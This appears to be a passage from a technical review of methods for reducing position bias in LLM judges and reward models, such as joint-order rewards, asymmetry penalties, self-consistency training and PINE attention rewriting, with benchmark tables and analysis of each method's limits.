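Training can target order directly. The J1 judges learned from 22,000 artificial pairs in which the better answer was known. For ordinary questions, a model produced the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the question. For maths problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. In one version of the training, the judge saw each pair in both orders and received this reward:

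R = 1 if it picked the better answer in both orders, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability p when it comes first and q when it comes second. Rewarding each verdict separately gives an average reward of (p + q)/2, while the joint reward averages pq. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, these are 0.60 and 0.27. If p and q were both 0.6, the separate rewards would still average 0.60, but the joint reward would average 0.36. For the same average accuracy, the joint reward is therefore highest when the judge is equally good in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would average 0.5 with separate rewards and 0 with the joint one.

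The next table shows results for the 8B judge on PPE Correctness. The last two columns follow from its accuracy in each order.

| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, joint reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

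The joint reward made the judge much more consistent, but not more accurate. Compared with separate rewards, the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 percentage points, and the share it got wrong in both orders rose by 5.8. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.3%.

The form of the reward may explain this. A judge gets no reward for being right in only one order, so its reward doesn't fall if it becomes consistently wrong about a pair it used to get right half of the time. The result was better on JudgeBench, where the share of pairs judged right in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, while the share judged wrong in both rose only from 27.5% to 28.5%.

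The remedy requires no extra computation per verdict after training, but the 8B judge's verdicts still depended on order for more than a quarter of the pairs.

### Penalizing asymmetry

The ByteDance framework puts a similar aim into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Its grader answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than another, and it sees every pair in both orders. Let p₁ be the probability it gives to a response winning when that response comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. For each pair, the loss is

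L = prediction error + 0.1 × (p₁ − p₂)²

The prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to the correct reply, which is the usual measure for language models. The table shows both parts for four invented graders. There, p₁ and p₂ refer to the better response, and the prediction error is averaged over the two orders.

| Grader | p₁ | p₂ | Prediction error | Order penalty |
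|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first slot | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.016 |
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Consistently wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Consistently right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

The order penalty is the same for the last three graders. A grader that always preferred the longer response, or the worse one, would incur no penalty. Only the prediction error, which depends on labels showing which response is better, distinguishes good judgement from consistently bad judgement.

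The penalty is also very small in the first row, where Xu, Zuo and colleagues chose a low weight to preserve some difference between the positions. After training on about 262,000 human-labelled pairs, their grader was almost equally accurate in both orders on familiar material (68.3% and 68.4%). On unfamiliar material, its accuracy was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other. Because the grader also trained on both orders, these figures don't show how much the penalty contributed.

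### Training on the grader's own verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu, went further and replaced the labels in the reward with ones derived from the grader's own verdicts. The grader judges the same pair eight times. The method averages those verdicts, adds the average of the labels it gave that pair earlier in training, and takes whichever response is ahead as the new label. Verdicts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get −1. Matching verdicts also get a small bonus if their written reasons resemble those in the other attempts.

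This reward doesn't compare the two orders. If a grader chose the first response in all eight attempts, the method would label the first response as better and reward the bias. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work on this danger, which they call spurious consensus. They use past labels to make new ones more stable, but this can't help if the bias was there from the start.

In practice, the grader became less sensitive to order. The table shows both-order accuracy for Qwen3-4B.

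| Training | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 74.2% | 56.1% |

Better judgement in general does not seem to explain the whole gain. On RewardBench, accuracy in a single order rose by only 1.7 points, from 78.6% to 80.3%, while both-order accuracy rose by 4.5 points. It's not obvious why a reward that ignores order should have this effect. The final test always used the model's most likely words, so few reversals could have come from chance, and steadier verdicts probably explain little of the gain by reducing them.

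The training also relied partly on human labels, which Liang and colleagues used to remove the pairs that the model already got right in all eight attempts. They kept the pairs that it got wrong every time, and for those the method would start by rewarding the wrong verdict.

Shuffling the responses is the simplest form of training. Rubric-ARM was trained this way, but the closely related Rubric-RM, which learned from examples without reinforcement learning, was already fairly stable. Shuffling during reinforcement learning can therefore explain little of the difference between Rubric-ARM and the heavily biased RRM-7B. The J1 results also suggest that shuffling has limits, because the judge trained on one random order per pair still judged 39% of pairs correctly in only one of the two orders.

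### Rewriting attention

A change to attention can rule out order effects without any training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that a typical language model responds to the order of the text only through the causal mask and the position information that attention uses. Their method, PINE, changes both.

Take a prompt with a question, answers A and B, and a request for a verdict. In every layer, each attention head follows these steps:

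1. It lets the tokens of A draw on all of B, and the tokens of B on all of A. Within each answer, tokens still draw only on themselves and earlier tokens.
2. It calculates attention between the parts of the prompt without any information about position. It averages over the length of each answer, so that a long answer doesn't score higher just for being long.
3. It assigns new positions. When A draws on B, the model treats B as the first answer and A as the second, and when B draws on A it does the reverse. For the tokens that come after both answers, the answer with the higher score from step 2 gets the nearer position.
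4. It calculates attention again with these positions and passes the result to the next layer.

None of the steps uses the original order of the answers. The vectors that enter the first layer don't depend on that order, so neither do the vectors that leave it, and the same is true of every later layer. The model therefore gives each possible verdict the same probability in both orders. This guarantee applies when each answer moves together with its label. If the labels A and B stay in place while the answers swap, the text of each part changes, and a preference for the letter A could still reverse the verdict.

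The guarantee also doesn't ensure fairness. If a model favours whichever answer is nearest to the verdict, under PINE it will favour the answer that attracts more attention, which may not be the better one. In early tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues added up the attention scores instead of averaging them, and the position bias turned into a bias towards length.

PINE looked most impressive on the reasoning part of RewardBench. The table gives the accuracy of six judges, and the midpoint is the average of a judge's accuracy in the two fixed orders.

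| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Midpoint | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

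Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But a judge that sees the pairs in random order should score close to the midpoint of its scores for the two fixed orders, and four of the six shuffled scores are lower than both fixed-order scores. Compared with the midpoint, PINE's effect ranges from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 6. Across all of RewardBench, it ranges from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 1.5.

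For pairs, PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run, which is roughly as long as judging both orders. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the whole benchmark was 65.9% when averaging over both orders and 66.7% with PINE. That gain is too small for most developers to justify rewriting the model's attention, which is impossible anyway if they can use the model only through a company's servers. With 20 documents in the prompt, PINE took about eight times as long as an ordinary run, which is still far less time than running every possible order.

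An older method blocks attention between the answers and gives them the same positions, so that the model processes them in parallel. It also makes the output independent of order, but Llama 3 8B scored only 61.7% with it. As with separate scoring, the model cannot compare the answers while it processes them, but here the tokens that produce the verdict can draw on both.

### How the 2024 methods have fared

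*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and Brown, 2024) presents set-based prompting, which also offers a guarantee. A user marks parts of the prompt as a set, and the method ensures that the order of those parts cannot affect the output. It works with any transformer, and its main attraction is that developers can add it to a model that has already been trained.

*Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that set-based prompting makes models less accurate because prompts in this form differ from anything in their training. Further training on such prompts significantly improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The method keeps its guarantee after this training, but loses the advantage of not requiring any. The study left pairwise comparison and summarization, among other uses, to future work, so its results may not carry over to graders.

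Developers of graders have mostly kept ordinary attention and relied on training instead. J1, the ByteDance framework, ConsistRM and Rubric-ARM all do this, and two of them also run the grader a second time with the order reversed when computing rewards for another model.

Attention calibration is a milder change. It assumes that the attention an answer receives is the sum of a part due to its relevance and a part due to its position, and it subtracts the position part. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a 2024 paper by Cheng-Yu Hsieh and others. One could estimate the position part by putting the same filler text in each slot. Suppose the filler receives attention of 0.30 in the first slot and 0.10 in the second, while answer A receives 0.45 in the first slot and answer B receives 0.30 in the second. Subtracting the filler's attention leaves A with 0.15 and B with 0.20, which puts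 B ahead.

This subtraction works only if position adds a fixed amount to the attention an answer would otherwise receive. If position multiplies that attention instead, subtraction corrects too much in some cases and too little in others. Even balanced attention may not produce balanced verdicts, because giving an answer more influence on the verdict does not always help it. Mukherjee and Sitaram reduced the bias by disabling selected attention heads, which suggests that it may be better to choose a correction by its effect on verdicts.

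### Which remedies came from memory research?

None of the strongest remedies came from memory research. PINE and attention calibration are based on how attention handles position. The training methods are based on a requirement that any fair grader should meet, whatever causes its bias. Separate scoring resembles the on-line judgements that Hastie and Park described, but can be used without a theory of memory.

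Theories of memory suggest two other changes. If limited capacity causes the bias, shorter lists might reduce it, but they would not eliminate it, since many judges are biased with only two candidates. In people, distraction before recall weakens the advantage of the last items, so putting unrelated text before the verdict might weaken a judge's preference for the last candidate. This would not help with the many judges that favour the first.

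Researchers could mimic rehearsal by repeating the candidate that the grader tends to neglect. For a grader that favours the second answer, they could present A, then B, then A again. Even if this reduced the bias, it would not show that the grader had forgotten A, because in a decoder the second copy of A can attend to B, unlike the first. If repetition still helped when researchers blocked attention from the second copy of A to B, easier retrieval would be the more likely explanation.
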